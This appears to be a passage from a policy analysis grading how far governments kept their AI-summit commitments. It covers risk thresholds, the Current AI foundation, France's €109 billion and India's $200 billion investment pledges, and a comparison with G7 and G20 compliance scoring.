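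The grade for risk thresholds is open to dispute because ministers in Seoul stated only an intention, and their officials may have exchanged drafts in private. But developers cannot use thresholds they have not seen, so the lack of published thresholds counts against the governments. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named the companies' frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes as the three initiatives on which the Paris summit most needed progress reports. They did not include the thresholds, although the ministers' deadline was only weeks away.

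They also describe a conference in November 2024 at which companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks. The British institute organised it with GovAI, the research centre where some of the authors work. So Britain, which had hosted an earlier summit, took stock of companies' progress before the Paris summit, rather than France.

A commitment can count as kept even if it has little effect. France promised a coalition for sustainable AI and formed one. By May 2025 its partners included 37 large companies and 14 countries, according to *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a briefing from the French foreign ministry. Those figures do not show whether AI uses any less electricity as a result.

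### Current AI and the New Delhi initiatives

France and its partners set up the Current AI foundation to carry out the public-interest plans from the Paris summit. Based in Paris, it pays for projects such as AI in more languages, tools to protect children, and controlled sharing of health and education data. Ten governments signed a charter to support it, including Germany, Chile, India and Nigeria. The Paris statement included no specific sum of money, whereas Current AI has an initial €400 million, though this is less than the French commission had wanted to spend every year.

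A year later, in New Delhi, the foundation demonstrated a prototype handheld device that recognises objects and answers spoken questions about them in several languages. It had built the device with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, and the two offered the open design to start-ups. The grade is "partly kept" because the prototype shows that the foundation does some work but gives little indication of how much of the €400 million has come in from its backers or reached projects.

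The New Delhi initiatives are harder to assess because the declaration required so little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that analysts had thought concrete commitments unlikely because of the summit's broad focus and the vague promises made at earlier summits.

Several of the initiatives were already complete when India announced them, so India could not fail to deliver them. A playbook on workforce changes, written with the International Labour Organization, and guidance on AI governance both came out during the summit. But the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools, had 22 partner countries and was still awaiting its formal launch.

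Each initiative also had far fewer supporters than the declaration. Nineteen countries joined the network of scientific institutions and 23 backed the principles on retraining workers, while 90 endorsed the main text. All of these initiatives were voluntary, yet roughly three-quarters of the endorsers stayed out of each one. The Global AI Impact Commons received its grade because India promised a collection of successful uses of AI and opened one. But the collection is meant to encourage other countries to copy those uses, and the number of examples in it does not measure whether they do.

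### France's €109 billion

Macron said in Paris that the summit had "confirmed" the €109 billion of private investment, according to the text of his speech on the government website Vie publique. Most of the total consisted of plans rather than signed contracts.

On the day of the announcement, the Reuters journalist Gabriel Stargardter listed the main pledges. The largest was up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, through the investment fund MGX. The Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion and Fluidstack, which rents out computing power for AI, pledged €10 billion. Digital Realty, Amazon, Apollo and Equinix pledged smaller amounts. With every pledge at its maximum, his list comes to about €97 billion. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* put the Emirati project at €30 to 50 billion, so the total could be €20 billion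 lower even if every investor kept its pledge.

Some of the money was not new. Amazon had already promised €1.2 billion in May 2024 at Choose France, Macron's yearly investment summit, as part of a €6 billion programme that runs to 2031. The foreign ministry still lists the full €6 billion among the results of the AI summit. Under the same heading, it lists the EU's €200 billion InvestAI plan, which is too large to be part of the €109 billion.

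Some of the investment described as private also has state backing. Nearly half of it depends on MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and MGX's partners in the French project include Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank.

The three largest pledges make up almost three-quarters of the total, and they have fared very differently.

Fluidstack's announcement was the most precise. Two French ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with the company for a site in Le Bosquel, a village near Amiens. Fluidstack said the first phase would start operating in 2026 and eventually hold close to 500,000 AI chips. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had abandoned the project. FrenchWeb's *FLUIDSTACK* points out that the company had never explained how it would raise the €10 billion, and that a 2026 opening was implausible for a site of that size. Meanwhile, Fluidstack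 had signed contracts with American AI companies and moved its head office to New York.

Macron then found a replacement. On 31 May, the Japanese investor SoftBank announced €45 billion for three giant data centres in northern France, including €10 billion for Le Bosquel, as Mediacités' *Data center à 10 milliards au Bosquel, près d’Amiens* (2026) reports. The village may still get its data centre, though several years late and from another company. Adding the 2025 pledges to those of 2026 would count the same site twice.

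The Emirati project has advanced furthest. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia plan eleven data centres on 90 hectares of farmland at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Lautier reports in *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne* that the prefect, the state's local representative, approved them on 29 July 2026. The construction firm Eiffage has a contract worth over €120 million for the electrical substation and shared infrastructure. ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW* reports that Mistral has reserved the first 96 megawatts, which should be ready in early 2028.

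These steps are real but small compared with what was announced. The contract is worth about 0.25% of the €50 billion, and the 96 megawatts are about 7% of the planned capacity. The entire first phase should cost €7.5 to 8.5 billion, according to Alliancy's *La France s'impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d'IA* (2026).

Opposition could slow the rest. Fouju has 650 inhabitants, and the regional environment authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. A petition against the project has 50,000 signatures. By October, opponents had gone to court, and Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir, le paradoxe énergétique du projet Mistral* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to them, complained that their lawsuits were paralysing the project.

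Brookfield's money was to come largely through Data4, a French data-centre company it owns. In June 2026 Data4 launched a project for a 700-megawatt campus at Escaudain, on the site of a steelworks that closed in 1988. Its president said the company always builds what it announces. At the time, Data4 was only signing the preliminary agreement to buy the land and had not yet applied for building permits, according to Mediacités' *Data centers* (2026). *Francja ma dość. Wyda 110 mld euro na własne SI*, published by the Polish technology site Telepolis, reports that Brookfield does not expect power for its project before 2029.

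The government's count is more encouraging. In January 2026, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), from the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, reported that the ministry had found 63 suitable sites and that developers had secured 26 of them. At the summit a year earlier, the government had named only 35 sites, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit*. Developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts of power. They had secured both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid for 5.8 gigawatts, or about a fifth. These figures include projects from Choose France, so they do not measure the €109 billion alone. They can also change quickly. The ministry listed Le Bosquel among its five most promising sites two months before the news of Fluidstack's withdrawal.

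The next round of announcements has the same problem. At Choose France in June 2026, the government claimed €93 billion of investment, much of it for AI. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) classes €45 billion as firm, all of it from SoftBank, and the rest as conditional upper limits or plans that run over many years. However, Mediacités reports that SoftBank put its project together in barely two months and that the feasibility studies had not yet begun, so even the €45 billion is firm only on paper.

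France's public spending on AI is much smaller and easier to check. Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office, found that the state had budgeted €1.1 billion for its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By mid-2025 it had used 35% of this budget. The state was slow to spend money it controlled itself, but the shortfall doesn't break a summit promise because the strategy predates the summit.

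### India's $200 billion

The Indian total is even harder to interpret. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, which was a forecast of what others would spend. A total of more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone also circulated.

Fortune suggested that Indian conglomerates probably accounted for much of Vaishnaw's figure. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable power. The pledges total $210 billion, roughly the amount the minister expected, but if both groups spent at a steady rate, they would have invested a little over $50 billion by February 2028, about a quarter of his figure. The other $150 billion or so would have to come from elsewhere, unless his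 total includes spending from the 2030s.

Foreign pledges do not fill that gap. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by 2030, but that figure covers the whole Global South, and in 2025 it had already promised India $17.5 billion. Google presented its $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, which it had announced the previous October. An Adani company is a partner in that hub, so Google and Adani may both be counting some of the same buildings in their pledges.

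A few agreements were more definite, though far smaller. The investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million purchase of shares in Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a Tata group data-centre business. A named customer makes a data centre much more likely to open, because lenders can see who will pay for it.

All this money is private, apart from the Indian government's separate programme of cheap processors for start-ups. The only fair grade before 2028 is therefore "Cannot be judged". A fair check at that point would count what companies had spent in India since the summit and leave out projects announced before it.

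### How the record compares with the G7 and G20

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked for decades whether G7 members keep their summit promises. It selects the most important commitments from each summit, often around 20, and scores every member's compliance with each one up to the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. G7 members typically reach about 75%. A sister group uses the same method to score G20 members, who typically reach around 70%.

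The conversion is generous, because a government that starts work on every promise and finishes none still gets 50%. The method also measures what governments do, whether or not it has any effect. An older study by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, which used a different scale, found that the governments at the economic summits of 1975 to 1989 had honoured only about a third of their measurable promises.

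Twelve of the 16 AI promises have a grade that fits the Toronto scale: six kept, three partly kept and three not kept. Scored as 1, 0 and −1, they average (6 − 3) ÷ 12 = 0.25, which converts to 63%. That is below the usual results for the G7 and G20, but the comparison is rough. Changing one grade from "kept" to "not kept" would lower the figure by eight points, and a different choice of promises could move it further. The Toronto group grades every member separately, so it has well over a hundred scores for each summit. A single grade for all 27 countries that wanted risk thresholds may not reflect the work of a country that tried hard to define them.

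Much of the evidence also comes from the governments themselves. French ministries counted the coalition's partners and the data-centre sites, and Indian officials counted the supporters of India's initiatives. Independent evidence exists mainly where a local newspaper, an auditor or a court had its own reason to investigate.

### What the kept promises have in common

Each of the six promises that were kept had an organisation with staff behind it from the start. Britain already had its taskforce, and its institute then ran the secretariat for the scientific report. The UN had officials to organise the Panel, and the network consisted of institutes that governments were already funding. No comparable body was responsible for defining risk thresholds. A responsible body is not enough, however, since France had a large team of organisers and still did not get companies to present their frameworks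 at the summit.

Four promises in the table had a deadline that has passed or that the responsible party can no longer meet. Three failed and the other was nearly three weeks late. The deadlines probably made these failures visible rather than causing them, because a promise without a date can stay "in progress" indefinitely. The companies' record suggests that deadlines help, since many of their safety frameworks appeared around the time they were due.

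A large announced sum is a poor guide to delivery unless someone has committed the money. Fluidstack's €10 billion was a figure in a press release, whereas the British taskforce had public money and staff.

Local support matters too, but it has not yet determined how fast projects advance in France. At Escaudain, local leaders want to replace lost industry and are working closely with Data4. At Fouju, residents and farmers' groups are fighting the loss of farmland, yet the project is further ahead, with an approval and a building contract. Support from the president's office may explain this lead. Telepolis notes that Macron's office gives large investors a single contact to guide them through the bureaucracy, and that it is unclear whether this will continue after his term ends in 2027.

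### Do governments keep only the promises that suit them?

The promises that governments kept may be ones they would have carried out anyway. Testing this requires knowing what a government wanted beforehand. Otherwise the argument can easily become circular, because any kept promise can be taken as proof that the government wanted it.

Sunak announced the British institute before the summit, and it served both his security aims and his hope of attracting investment. India's collection of successful uses of AI fitted its national strategy from 2018. A review of safety frameworks did not fit France's priorities, since its government thought the earlier summits had focused too much on danger, and France dropped it.

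The Le Bosquel supercomputer project is a clear counterexample. Macron wanted it enough to put his name to the announcement, but it failed because Fluidstack found better business in America. A government's support may not be enough when a project depends on a private company.

The American safety institute is a partial counterexample, because some of its work continued under a government that disliked the idea of AI safety. The Trump administration still had its own reason to keep the testing that served national security. The UN Panel also went ahead although the United States voted against appointing its members, because most other governments wanted it and one state's objection could not stop them.

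None of the six kept promises obviously required a government to give up something it wanted to keep. That supports the sceptic, but it is also to be expected of texts that governments write by consensus and sign voluntarily. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that a high rate of compliance with treaties may only mean that states promised little beyond what they already planned to do. The risk thresholds could have been an exception, because governments would have faced pressure to act when one of their own companies crossed them, but governments never agreed on any.
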